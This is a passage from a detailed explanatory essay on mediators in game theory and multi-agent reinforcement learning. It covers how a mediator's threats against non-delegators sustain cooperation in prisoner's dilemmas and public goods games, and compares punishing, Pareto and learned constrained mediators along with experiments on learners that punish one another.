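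## Why a mediator's threat against non-delegators can be credible

A group fine works only if members commit to it beforehand, because nobody wants to pay for it once the round is over. Members could instead delegate to a mediator, which decides whether they contribute and can base that decision on who has delegated. If someone refuses to delegate, the mediator can stop contributing on behalf of the others, or contribute less often, so it needs no fines.

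*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) develops the theory for a mediator with very little power. The mediator follows a plan that everyone knows, but it can't force anyone to delegate to it.

### What a mediator can achieve

The mediator's plan states, for every possible set of delegates, which actions it will take for them. These can be random and coordinated with one another. Each player then either picks one of the game's original actions or delegates. The plan is a mediated equilibrium if no player gains by refusing to delegate when all others delegate. In other words, for every player i and every action that i could take alone,

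payoff of i if all n players delegate ≥ payoff of i from acting alone while the mediator plays its plan for the other n − 1.

According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that whatever a mediator can achieve in equilibrium when players send it detailed messages, it can also achieve by asking each player only whether to act for them.

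Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff the group can reach. A game is symmetric if all players have the same options and payoffs depend on what players do, not on who does it. The public goods games in the experiments are symmetric because members have equal endowments and returns.

Let v be the highest average payoff the group can reach. The mediator chooses actions that produce v and assigns them to the delegates at random, so each delegate expects v. It also needs a threat that keeps anyone who refuses to delegate from expecting more than v. Such a threat must exist. If it didn't, then by the minimax theorem a player would have a strategy that guaranteed more than v on average, whatever the others did. Since the game is symmetric, all players could use that strategy at once and average more than v, which is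 impossible.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example in which players choose between two machines to run their jobs. The first machine always takes slightly more than one minute. With ten players, the second takes no time if at most nine use it, and one minute if all ten do. Everyone prefers the second machine whatever the others do, so all ten wait a minute. A mediator can send one randomly chosen delegate to the first machine and the rest to the second, which cuts the expected wait to about six seconds each. If anyone refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the others to the second machine, so the one who refused waits at least a minute.

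Randomising fails when players differ too much. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, a small job and a large one share a fast machine and a slow one. Total waiting time, weighted by job size, is lowest if the small job goes to the slow machine. The small job waits 3.83 units of time there, but would wait at most 3.41 on the fast machine, even with the large job there too. No threat can therefore make the small job's owner accept the slow machine for certain, and the weighted total in the best mediated equilibrium is 21 percent above the minimum.

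"Strong" in the paper's title means that no group of players can refuse together and coordinate their actions so that all of them earn more. An ordinary mediated equilibrium only ensures that no single player gains by refusing. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarises when strong ones exist. A symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff if it is "balanced", which roughly means that the group's total can be divided so that no subgroup would do better on its own. If the game isn't balanced, the plan can still be made safe against groups of up to k players whenever k! (the product of the numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of players. This condition always holds for k = 1. With four players, the result covers pairs, because 2 divides 4, but not necessarily groups of three, because 6 does not.

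The game that Fehr and Gächter used in Zurich has a strong mediated equilibrium. If the mediator contributes all the members' tokens when all four delegate and nothing otherwise, each member earns 32 tokens by delegating. Three members who left together could earn at most 24 on average, by contributing all their tokens. One or two members who left could earn at most 20 on average.

### A threat that costs nothing

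The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Ivanov and colleagues' version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator −5. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end with 0 each.

Suppose a mediator offers to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows what a player earns.

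| Player's choice | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Delegate | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Delegating weakly dominates defecting, meaning that a player who delegates never earns less than by defecting and sometimes earns more. If the other player acts alone, the mediator defects for the delegate, who earns the same as by defecting. If the other player also delegates, the delegate earns 2, compared with 0 from defecting. Delegating also earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

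The mediator can credibly threaten to defect against a non-delegator because defecting is the delegate's best reply to anything the non-delegator might do. If the non-delegator defects, defecting gives the delegate 0 instead of −5. The delegate would also defect if they could take back control after learning that the other player had refused to delegate.

The promise to cooperate is what must be binding here. Once both players have delegated, each earns 2 but would earn 7 if the mediator secretly defected on that player's behalf alone. If either could withdraw at the last moment, both would, and each would again earn 0. Tennenholtz points out that a player who accepts the mediator's offer is committed to the action the plan prescribes.

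Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing. But that player loses nothing either, so a player who doubts that the other will delegate has no reason to refuse. Under the committed group fine, by contrast, a member who contributed while others held back lost 10 tokens by doing so.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show in *Group Dominant Strategies* that delegating to a mediator is the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma for each player and for the pair, whatever anyone outside the arrangement does. They describe the dilemma as "in a way, the only example" of a game in which a mediator can achieve this knowing only who has delegated. In other games, it would also have to observe the actions of the players who refuse.

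### A threat that costs the delegates something

With three players, a free-rider can profit from cooperation between the other two. In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, each of three players has one token to keep or contribute, and the pool is doubled and shared equally. Compared with the outcome when nobody contributes, each player gains 2C/3 if C players contribute, and each contributor gives up 1. If everyone contributes, all three gain 1. If only two contribute, they each gain 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and the third gains 4/3.

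A mediator that always earns as much as it can for its delegates doesn't contribute for a single delegate, who would lose 1/3, but contributes for any two. The third player then prefers to stay out, which earns 4/3, rather than join, which earns 1. Each of the two delegates stays in because leaving would reduce its gain from 1/3 to 0. In equilibrium, only two of the three players delegate.

To bring in the third player, the mediator must make staying out less attractive. If it contributes for two delegates with probability p, the outsider gains 4p/3 on average and each delegate gains p/3. Staying out is no better than joining when

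4p/3 ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.75.

| Chance of contributing for two delegates | Average gain of each delegate | Average gain of the outsider | Outsider's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 75 percent, the outsider gains nothing by staying out, and the threat is as mild as it can be. If the third player refuses anyway, the two delegates gain 0.25 each instead of 0.33. Delegating is also weakly dominant under this plan, because it gains a player 0.25 if exactly one of the others delegates and makes no difference otherwise.

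When an agent does not delegate, the mediator makes its delegates cooperate less often. Ivanov and colleagues stress that this does not punish the outsider, but it resembles a fine in that both sides lose. Compared with a mediator that always contributes for two delegates, the outsider loses 0.33 on average and the delegates lose 0.08 each.

Neither delegate would want to abandon the threat alone, because a player acting independently always gains by keeping the token rather than contributing it. As a pair, though, they are tempted to abandon it, since both gain if both are certain to contribute. Without a mediator, they could not trust each other to do so. The mediator can guarantee that both contribute, which makes cooperation possible but also makes it possible to forgive the outsider.

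### What makes the plan binding

The two-player threat would be credible without commitment, but the three-player threat depends on it. One requirement is that players hand over their actions before they know who else has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe the plan as a conditional contract that lists what the mediator will do on behalf of those who sign, given every possible choice by those who don't. In a computer network, the mediator might be a router through which all the players' messages must pass, so a player who has signed can no longer send a different action.

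A trusted adviser who could only recommend an action privately to each player could not do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, any player told to cooperate would earn more by defecting, so no system of recommendations can produce cooperation among selfish players. Davis and colleagues therefore place mediators between such advisers and a central authority that can dictate everyone's actions.

The outsider must also know the plan and believe it. If the mediator plans to contribute exactly 75 percent of the time, the outsider is indifferent, so the slightest doubt that it will follow the plan makes staying out the better choice. If the outsider thinks there is a one in four chance that the mediator will relent and always contribute, the mediator must plan to contribute no more than two thirds of the time to deter them. A threat never to contribute when only two players delegate could still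 deter an outsider who put the chance of relenting as high as 75 percent. But the two delegates would then gain nothing if someone refused to delegate by mistake or out of stubbornness.

A random plan is especially hard to check. If the mediator contributes for two delegates in one round, it may have followed the draw or ignored it. Players would need to see the draw, or the results of many rounds, to tell which.

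Finally, the threat is credible only if the mediator cannot reconsider. Once the third player has refused to delegate, having the delegates contribute for certain would raise their gains from 0.25 to 0.33 and the outsider's from 1 to 1.33, so all three players would agree to drop the threat. But if they can drop it, the third player has good reason to refuse in the first place. As Holmström argued about teams, people who are free to change their minds will not give up gains they can still share.

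### Does this explain credibility or assume it?

One might object that this assumes the mediator's threats are credible instead of explaining why they are, since the theory defines a mediator as reliable.

*Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games*, an unsigned course paper, gives an example of a threat that is not credible. Two players move in turn. The first can choose a safe option worth 3 to the first and 8 to the second, or offer a deal worth 5 to each. The second can break the deal and take 10, leaving the first with 2. The first could then retaliate, which would reduce the second's payoff to 0 but also the first's own from 2 to 1. A selfish first player would not retaliate, so the second would break the deal, and the first does better to choose the safe option.

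If the first player can delegate at the start to a mediator bound to retaliate, the second player keeps the deal and both earn 5. *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* compares the mediator to a machine that can't change its behaviour once switched on. The example shows what such a mediator would achieve but doesn't explain how to create one. The second player earns 5 instead of the 8 from the safe option, so making a threat credible does not necessarily help everyone.

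In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the objection applies only to the mediator's cooperation when both players delegate. The theory has to assume that cooperation, but it doesn't have to assume that the mediator will carry out its threat, because a selfish player would do so anyway. In the three-player game, the theory has to assume both.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz note that an authority that could see everyone's actions and impose unlimited fines could trivially enforce any outcome, but that such authorities hardly exist. Their mediator can't fine or exclude anyone, and only needs to keep its word about actions that players have voluntarily handed over. In theory, this is enough for a group to achieve the highest possible total payoff in symmetric games.

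A central mediator also avoids two problems with conditional commitments that players make directly to each other, which can contradict one another or leave the outcome undetermined. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to beat any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match each other, mutual defection satisfies their promises as well as mutual cooperation does. With a mediator, each player only chooses whether to delegate, and the mediator's plan specifies what to do for every combination of choices.

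But the theory does not explain why the mediator keeps to the plan. A well-meaning mediator that cares only about its current delegates will contribute for two of them with certainty, which lets the third player free-ride. Something outside the game must hold it to the plan, such as software that nobody can alter after players have delegated, or the prospect of losing the trust of future groups. For the three-player game, the objection is therefore largely right. The mediator gathers the commitment problem in one place, where it may be easier to solve, but does not solve it.

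### A mediator that makes no threats

A threat can also harm the delegates when it fails to deter refusal. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) criticises a design it calls the Punishing Mediator. This mediator maximises total payoffs if everyone delegates. If anyone refuses, it uses the delegates to reduce the refusers' payoffs as far as possible, however much this lowers the delegates' own payoffs. On a restaurant booking platform, for example, if one customer chose independently, it would send everyone else to the same restaurant. In a large group of agents that are still learning, someone will nearly always be refusing, so delegates would spend most of their time punishing.

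McAleer and colleagues propose a Pareto Mediator instead. It works as follows:

1. Every player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it.
2. The mediator calculates what each player would earn if everyone carried out their submitted action.
3. It leaves the actions of non-delegates alone. If at least two players have delegated, it looks for actions for them that would leave none of them with less than the amount in step 2.
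4. Among these, it chooses the actions that give the delegates the highest total.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above submit "defect" and delegate, they would earn 0 each, so the mediator changes both actions to "cooperate" and each earns 2. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator can't help the cooperator without reducing the defector's payoff of 7, so it changes nothing. Each player therefore does best to submit "defect" and delegate. If the other player refuses to delegate, the submitted "defect" already protects the one who delegated, so the mediator needs no separate threat.

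McAleer and colleagues prove two guarantees for two-player games. First, delegating an action is never worse than taking the same action independently. Second, in any equilibrium without randomisation where both players delegate, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game. These guarantees don't rule out an equilibrium in which both players refuse to delegate and defect, because delegating alone changes nothing.

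Neither guarantee extends to larger groups, and McAleer and colleagues warn that refusing may then sometimes weakly dominate delegating. In the three-player public goods game, for example, suppose that everyone submits "keep". If two players delegate, the Pareto Mediator contributes for both, because this raises each of their gains from 0 to 1/3. The third player gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. The mediator still ensures that no delegate does worse than if everyone had carried out their submitted actions, but it doesn't ensure that a player does at least as well by delegating as by staying out while the others delegate.

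The Pareto Mediator is thus safe for its delegates but can't deter free-riding in this game. The 75 percent plan can deter it, and the delegates lose little if the plan fails. McAleer and colleagues compare their mediator only with one that punishes as hard as possible, so their criticism applies less to a plan that uses the mildest effective threat.

The promise to delegates also depends on the mediator knowing players' payoffs. If it misjudges them, it may move a player to an option they like less. Players can then stop delegating, which limits the damage. They wouldn't have that protection under a central planner who can force them to comply.

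### When the mediator misreads who has delegated

All of this assumes that the mediator knows who has delegated. Ivanov and colleagues, for instance, rule out players pretending to delegate and then defecting. The calculations that follow extend the theory and do not come from these papers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can make two kinds of mistake. With probability μ, it mistakes a defector for a delegator and cooperates on behalf of the other player, which resembles missed punishment. With probability ν, it fails to recognize that both players have delegated and defects for both, which resembles false punishment.

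If the other player delegates, a player who also delegates expects 2(1 − ν). A player who defects expects 7μ, because the defector earns 7 when the mediator is fooled and 0 otherwise. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium if

2(1 − ν) ≥ 7μ.

If the two error rates are equal, they can be at most 2/9, or about 22 percent. But μ matters three and a half times as much as ν, the false-alarm rate, because each percentage point of μ adds 0.07 to a defector's expected payoff, while each point of ν takes only 0.02 from a delegate's. A false alarm does little harm because it only returns the players to the 0 they would have earned without a mediator. Under peer punishment, by contrast, a contributor fined by mistake ends up with less than if nobody could punish.

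Even a small μ removes the safety of delegating. Against a defector, a delegate now earns −5 whenever the mediator is fooled, an average of −5μ, whereas defecting would earn 0. Delegating is no longer weakly dominant, and a player must be reasonably confident that the other will delegate too. If the alternative is that the other defects, the chance that they delegate must be at least

5μ / (2(1 − ν) − 2μ).

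| Rate of each error | Both delegate | Defecting against a delegate | Delegating against a defector | Chance of the other delegating needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 5% | 1.90 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 14% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.40 | −1.00 | 83% |

At 20 percent, mutual delegation is still an equilibrium, but players will reach it only if they are almost sure that the others will delegate. The dilemma becomes a coordination game like the one the committed group fine creates.

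A mediator can do better by checking twice, with independent errors, and cooperating only if both checks show that both players have delegated. At an error rate of 20 percent per check, a defector fools it only 4 percent of the time, though it wrongly defects in 36 percent of cases where both have delegated. Two delegates earn 1.28 instead of 1.60, but delegating is now worthwhile if the other player has at least a 17 percent chance of delegating, down from 83 percent. This reverses the logic of an agreement rule, since requiring several confirmations before cooperating catches more defectors but also causes more false alarms.

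The 75 percent plan in the three-player game has no room for error, because it leaves the outsider exactly indifferent between delegating and staying out. Suppose the mediator mistakes an outsider for a delegate 10 percent of the time and, equally often, mistakes full delegation for incomplete delegation and so contributes for all three only with probability p. It must then lower p from 75 to about 70 percent. If p is 0, so that the mediator contributes only when it believes everyone has delegated, the plan works with error rates of up to 43 percent. But the two delegates would then gain nothing from delegating whenever the mediator correctly sees that the third player has stayed out.

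## Training a mediator alongside reinforcement learners

The 75 percent plan is easy to calculate for three players in a one-round game. In larger or longer games, the right plan is rarely known in advance, so the mediator may have to discover it while the players are still learning. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to increase their own reward. In groups of three or more, a mediator that only maximised its delegates' earnings either let others free-ride or attracted few delegates. A mediator that also had to make delegating worthwhile achieved most of the possible gain from cooperation.

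### How the agents and the mediator learn

Each agent has two small neural networks. The "actor" gives the probability of choosing each action, and the "critic" estimates how much reward the agent can expect. If an action earns more than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The agents share neither networks nor experience, so each learns to cooperate only if cooperating earns it more reward.

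Each round of play has four steps:

1. Each agent picks one of the game's actions or an extra action, "commit", which means delegating to the mediator.
2. The mediator receives the list of agents that delegated, known as the coalition, and chooses an action for each of them.
3. The agents and the mediator play these actions, and every agent receives its reward.
4. The agents and the mediator use the results to update their networks.

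The mediator uses a single actor network for all coalitions, with the coalition as one of its inputs, so it can learn to act differently for two delegates than for three. In the one-round public goods games, where all players are alike, this input is just the number of delegates, and the mediator contributes with the same probability for each.

The mediator also has a critic, which estimates the rewards of all agents, including those that did not delegate. It can do this even for coalitions that did not form, so what an agent earns by delegating can be compared with what it would have earned without delegating. Training the critic requires every agent's observations and rewards, but the mediator can play without the critic afterwards.

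### The two constraints

The simplest mediator maximises the total reward of whoever has delegated. Ivanov and colleagues call it "naive". Their "constrained" mediator must also meet two conditions, on average over the coalitions an agent might face:

- Joining must not hurt: an agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would have earned by staying out.
- Staying out must not pay: an agent that stays out should expect no more than it would have earned by delegating.

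In a one-round game where agents decide independently, these conditions are mathematically the same. They differ in how the mediator tries to satisfy them. It can give delegates a better deal, or it can make their cooperation less useful to outsiders. The objective therefore has a separate weight for each. When the mediator chooses an action for delegate i, it maximises

(total reward of the delegates) + λᵢ × (reward of i) − Σ ωⱼ × (reward of j),

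where the sum covers every agent j that has not delegated, and rewards include those expected later in the game.

The weights λ and ω are Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices for violating a constraint. After each round of training, the weight on an outsider's reward changes as follows:

new log ω = old log ω − (learning rate) × (value of joining − value of staying out).

If staying out is worth more than joining, ω rises, and the mediator becomes less likely to take actions that benefit the outsider. If joining is worth more, ω falls. The rule for λ has the same form.

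The three-player public goods game shows how this can lead to the 75 percent plan. If the mediator contributes for two delegates, they gain 2/3 of a token between them and the outsider gains 4/3. Leaving λ aside, the mediator values this at 2/3 − 4ω/3, which is positive only if ω is below 0.5. When the mediator contributes more than 75 percent of the time, players do better by staying out, so ω rises and the mediator contributes less. Below 75 percent, ω falls and the mediator contributes more. So ω should settle near 0.5 and the probability of contributing near 75 percent.

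The adjustment is gradual. At this game's learning rate of 0.001, a mediator that always contributes for two delegates would raise ω by about 40 percent per thousand updates. Training lasted 20,000 iterations.

The outsider's weight also helps make the mediator's threat credible, because it removes the mediator's incentive to forgive. At a weight of 0.5, the mediator gains nothing by contributing for two delegates after the third has refused. The designers write this commitment into the mediator's objective, and the agents learn about the threat from experience.

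### Results in one-round games

In the prisoner's dilemma, even the naive mediator sustained cooperation. The two agents cooperated less than 1 percent of the time without a mediator. When they had one, they delegated to it about 96 percent of the time. The mediator cooperated 98 percent of the time when both agents delegated, but only about 1 percent when just one did. It needed no constraint because defecting against an agent that doesn't delegate is already best for the agent that does.

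The public goods games had 3, 10 or 25 players. In the table, a reward of 0 means nobody contributed, and 1 means everyone did.

| Players | Reward, no mediator | Reward, naive mediator | Agents delegating to it | Reward, constrained mediator | Agents delegating to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 66% | 0.891 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 16% | 0.827 | 96% |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 12% | 0.817 | 93% |

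With three players, the naive mediator contributed for two delegates with probability 0.993. That removed the threat, so the third agent stayed out and free-rode on the other two. The constrained mediator contributed for two delegates with probability 0.774, close to the theoretical 0.75, and for three with probability 0.996. Ivanov and colleagues were surprised that it learned the mixed strategy so precisely. They suggest that agents trying to exploit the others corrected the mediator whenever it strayed from that strategy.

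In the larger groups, the naive mediator failed for a different reason. Each contributed token returned only 0.2 tokens to each member, so a coalition gained from contributing only if it had at least six members. In theory, six agents could delegate while the rest free-rode, which would give a reward of 0.6 with ten players and 0.24 with 25. But on average, fewer than two agents out of ten delegated, and about three out of 25. The mediator almost never contributed for such small coalitions, so delegating earned an agent no more than keeping its token.

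The constrained mediator's plan for ten players also seems close to the mildest effective threat. With nine delegates, an outsider gains 1.8 tokens if the mediator contributes and 1 token by joining. To make joining at least as good as staying out, the mediator can contribute at most 56 percent of the time. If each agent independently delegates 96 percent of the time, all ten do so in about two thirds of rounds. A mediator that always contributed for ten delegates and 56 percent of the time for fewer would then contribute about 85 percent of the time overall, close to the measured rate of 86 percent.

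This calculation also shows why the threat must be mild in a large group. If 25 agents each delegate 93 percent of the time, all 25 delegate in only about 18 percent of rounds. A mediator that contributed only when all of them delegated would lose more than four fifths of the possible gain.

Ivanov and colleagues average the public goods results over ten training runs and do not report how much the runs differed. The figures for 25 players are slightly inconsistent. If 93 percent of agents delegated and the mediator contributed for 82 percent of them, the reward should be about 0.76, but the reported reward is 0.817. One run in which delegation and contributions both collapsed could explain the gap.

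The condition that joining must not hurt matters more when players differ. In another two-player game, each player earns 1 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation, but the second player can also sacrifice its own payoff, so that it gets 0 and the first gets 5. The naive mediator usually chose the sacrifice because 5 is the highest total, and the second agent almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose cooperation 60 percent of the time and the sacrifice 40 percent, and both agents delegated at least 98 percent of the time. The second agent could then expect about 1.2, slightly more than from mutual defection, while the first could expect about 3.2, because the constraint does not require an equal division.

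### Repeated play and longer commitment

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a public goods game that lasts ten turns. Each agent starts with one unit and can contribute half of what it has in each turn. Whatever it earns carries over to the next, so cooperation compounds. In one version, agents decided in every turn whether to delegate. In the other, they decided once for all ten turns. The results for three players were:

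| Delegation lasts | Reward, no mediator | Reward, naive mediator | Reward, constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.019 | 0.145 | 0.478 |
| Ten turns | 0.017 | 0.963 | 0.986 |

When delegation lasted one turn, two thirds of agents delegated to the naive mediator, as in the one-round game, but the reward was only 0.145. Compounding explains the difference, since each agent ends with 57.7 units if all three contribute in every turn, but the average is 8.3 if the same two contribute throughout and the third free-rides.

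A ten-turn commitment makes the threat unnecessary in this game. A player who stays out while the other two contribute ends the first turn with 1.67 units, rather than the 1.5 it would have by joining. Over ten turns, however, it ends with 15.7 units by staying out and 57.7 by joining. An agent that must choose once for the whole game therefore does better to delegate, even if the mediator contributes for the other two either way.

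The constrained mediator raised delegation to 80 percent when agents could choose every turn whether to delegate, but did not achieve full cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this may be because they used constant weights, when the best weights might vary with the turn and the agents' wealth, or because a mediator may be unable to achieve more when agents can leave at any time.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma shows another advantage of long commitments. If both players cooperate, one loses 1 and the other gains 4 in the first round, and each gains 2 in the second. When the player who loses in the first round could decide separately for each round, it delegated in the first only about 1 percent of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, it delegated 99 percent of the time, because the second round more than made up for the loss. The mediator then has to make delegating worthwhile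 only over the whole period, rather than in every round. But an agent that would do better by leaving can't do so until the period ends.

With ten players in the ten-turn game, the constrained mediator earned 0.729, while the naive one earned almost nothing. The paper's table lists delegation as lasting one turn, but its text describes it as lasting the whole game. If the text is right, long commitments alone were not enough in the larger group. If the table is right, the constrained mediator did well even though agents could leave every turn.

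### Punishing and Pareto mediators among learners

The large-group results support an earlier warning by McAleer and colleagues that harsh threats work badly while agents are still learning. In simulations, they compared the Punishing Mediator, which uses the agents who delegate to it to hurt anyone who refuses to delegate, with the Pareto Mediator, which leaves no delegating agent worse off than the agents' submitted actions would have. In most of the games, the agents usually repeated the action that had earned them the most so far and tried random actions less often over time.

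In games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator when there were two players with two actions each. It fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew, and in games with many actions few agents delegated to it. The number of players matters because larger groups are less likely to delegate unanimously. If each agent delegates half the time at first, two agents both delegate in a quarter of rounds, but ten agents all delegate in only one round in 1,024.

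McAleer and colleagues also simulated bookings at 300 restaurants, each with room for one to ten customers. They estimated customers' tastes from Yelp reviews in Massachusetts. With exact data on these tastes, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant, and better than the Punishing Mediator or no mediator.

They then added private tastes that the mediator could not see, worth up to 2 points for each restaurant. Customers tended to stop delegating, so total satisfaction was much higher with the Pareto Mediator than with the central planner, and still higher than without a mediator.

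The last test was Cleanup, a game in which two agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. At the start of each episode, each agent chose whether to delegate for the whole episode. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator 100 percent of the time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards rose well above the level without a mediator. Agents never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator, which left the average reward about the same as without a mediator but greatly reduced the lower of the two rewards.

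Part of this contrast comes from the choice of games. Cleanup had only two agents, so it did not test the Pareto Mediator's weakness, that a third agent can free-ride on a cooperating pair. Ivanov and colleagues' constrained mediator largely prevents such free-riding. Neither study tested both mediators on the same game, so it is unclear which would do better in a large group with both free-riding and private tastes.

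### Later learned mediators

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) trains a mediator that only chooses which agent acts first in each round. The other agents then respond to this leader. Agents can't refuse the mediator's choice, so the mediator doesn't need them to delegate to it. It is trained to maximise the total reward of whichever agent earns least.

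One of the games is a four-round version of Chicken. A leader who goes straight earns 7 and leaves the follower 2, but if the leader brakes, both earn 6. Two selfish agents who take turns leading and always go straight end with 18 each, instead of the 24 they would get by always braking. The mediator uses past rewards to help pick the leader, so an agent that has taken more than its share is less likely to lead again.

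This incentive disappears in the last round. In a simplified test, an agent learned to brake in the first three rounds and go straight in the fourth, which would leave the two agents with total rewards of 25 and 20. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end. A transfer of up to 5 could reduce the last leader's reward for going straight from 7 to 2, below the 6 it would get for braking. With this threat, the agent learned to brake in all four rounds.

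The complete mediator achieved the fairest possible result in Chicken with both two and four players, and came close in a similar prisoner's dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or voting by the agents. However, it relies on a final transfer that is effectively a fine paid to another player, a power the mediators in the other experiments lack.

In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller that intervenes in repeated games between language models. Without intervention, the models often settled on an outcome that was poor for everyone. The controller learned only from the players' total welfare and had no access to the models' internals.

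In simple two-player games and similar dilemmas, the trained mediator did significantly better than never intervening or always intervening. It matched middling hand-written mediators without needing adjustment for each game, and it learned to intervene mainly where the models had trouble coordinating. But a mediator trained with one prompt worked poorly with others, and it could beat the best hand-written mediator only under the prompt that suited it best. It may therefore have learned how models respond to particular wording more than a general way to sustain cooperation.

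### What the mediator can misread

None of these studies appears to let the mediator be wrong about who has delegated. Ivanov and colleagues rule this out by having the mediator carry out delegates' actions. They suggest that cryptography might provide the same guarantee without a central mediator. The closest case is the restaurant simulation, where the mediator misjudged what customers wanted but always knew who had delegated.

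*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) also studies a mediator that does not know what players want. The mediator learns their preferences from the outcomes of play and steers them with payments and recommendations. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the upper bound on how far the result falls short of the mediator's best outcome is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound on average payments is inversely proportional to the eighth root, so halving it takes 256 times as many.

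Mistakes about who has delegated could harm a mediator that is still learning more than one with a fixed plan, because the learning mediator would learn from false records. Suppose that in the three-player public goods game, two agents always delegate and the third delegates half the time. In 20 percent of the rounds when the third agent does not delegate, the mediator mistakenly records that it did. In those rounds, the mediator contributes for the other two, and the third agent gains 4/3 tokens, which the mediator records as a delegate's reward. The average reward it records for the third agent when delegating is therefore 1.06 tokens, when the true reward is 1.

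If the mediator adjusted its weight using these records, it would contribute for two delegates about 79 percent of the time. The third agent would in fact earn an average of 1.11 tokens by staying out and 1 by joining, so it would learn to stay out more often. A larger share of the rewards of apparent delegates would then come from free-riding, which would make delegation look even more attractive in the mediator's records. To deter the third agent from staying out at this error rate, the mediator would have to contribute for two delegates at most about 69 percent of the time.

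## Reinforcement learners that punish one another

Without a mediator, reinforcement learners have to sanction one another directly. Researchers either give each agent an action that lowers another agent's reward, usually along with its own, and let it learn when to punish, or they program the punishment in. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), for example, cooperators fine all their defecting neighbours with a set probability and lose some of their own reward for each fine, so agents only have to learn whether to cooperate.

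Built-in punishers of this kind never punish the wrong agent. Agents that learn to punish must find out whether punishing is worthwhile and whom to punish. Early in training they act largely at random, so they make mistakes even without added noise in the game.

### Why learners need a reward for punishing

Unlike many people, a program that only maximises its own reward has no tendency to give up some of that reward to fine others when the benefits come later and go to everyone.

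In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested how punishment affects cooperation among reinforcement learners. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, depending on the condition, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player from another pair (third-party punishment) or both. They observed each player's latest move without error. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, but the environment gave a bounty to anyone who punished a defector.

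With a bounty of 7, an agent that punished a defector still lost a net 3 points. Agents did not learn to punish, and no population converged to cooperation, even when agents could choose partners by reputation and punishing defectors improved the punisher's reputation. With a bounty of 12, punishers gained a net 2 points, and cooperation emerged under every arrangement.

Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators at first, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350, after they had learned to target defectors. Under third-party punishment, agents cooperated more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators and ended up with less total reward. Populations with both kinds of punishment had the lowest reward, even though they cooperated most.

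The bounty also creates a problem, because punishers earn less as defectors become rare. Under direct punishment, agents punished less as cooperation spread, and some defection persisted. With random pairing, defection and punishment then rose and fell in small cycles.

Errors in the record would make this worse, as a calculation not in the paper shows. A punisher gains 2 points by punishing a defector and loses 10 by punishing a cooperator, so it gains on average only if more than five in six targets are defectors. If agents misread 10 percent of actions, punishing apparent defectors would lose points on average once more than 64 percent of agents cooperated. At 90 percent cooperation, half of the apparent defectors would be cooperators, and the bounty would have to be at least 20 for punishers to break even.

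Random exploration also causes errors, because the punishing network continued to choose at random at least 20 percent of the time. With two options, half of the random choices are wrong, so even an agent that had learned perfectly would punish at least one cooperator in ten and fail to punish at least one defector in ten. This is hard to reconcile with Dasgupta and Musolesi's finding that direct punishers eventually punish almost only defectors, unless their measurements leave out the random choices.

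### Punishers that lose their accuracy

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a larger bounty, in which groups of eight agents collected berries on a grid. One of the 24 types of berry was poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, the poison reduced the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1.

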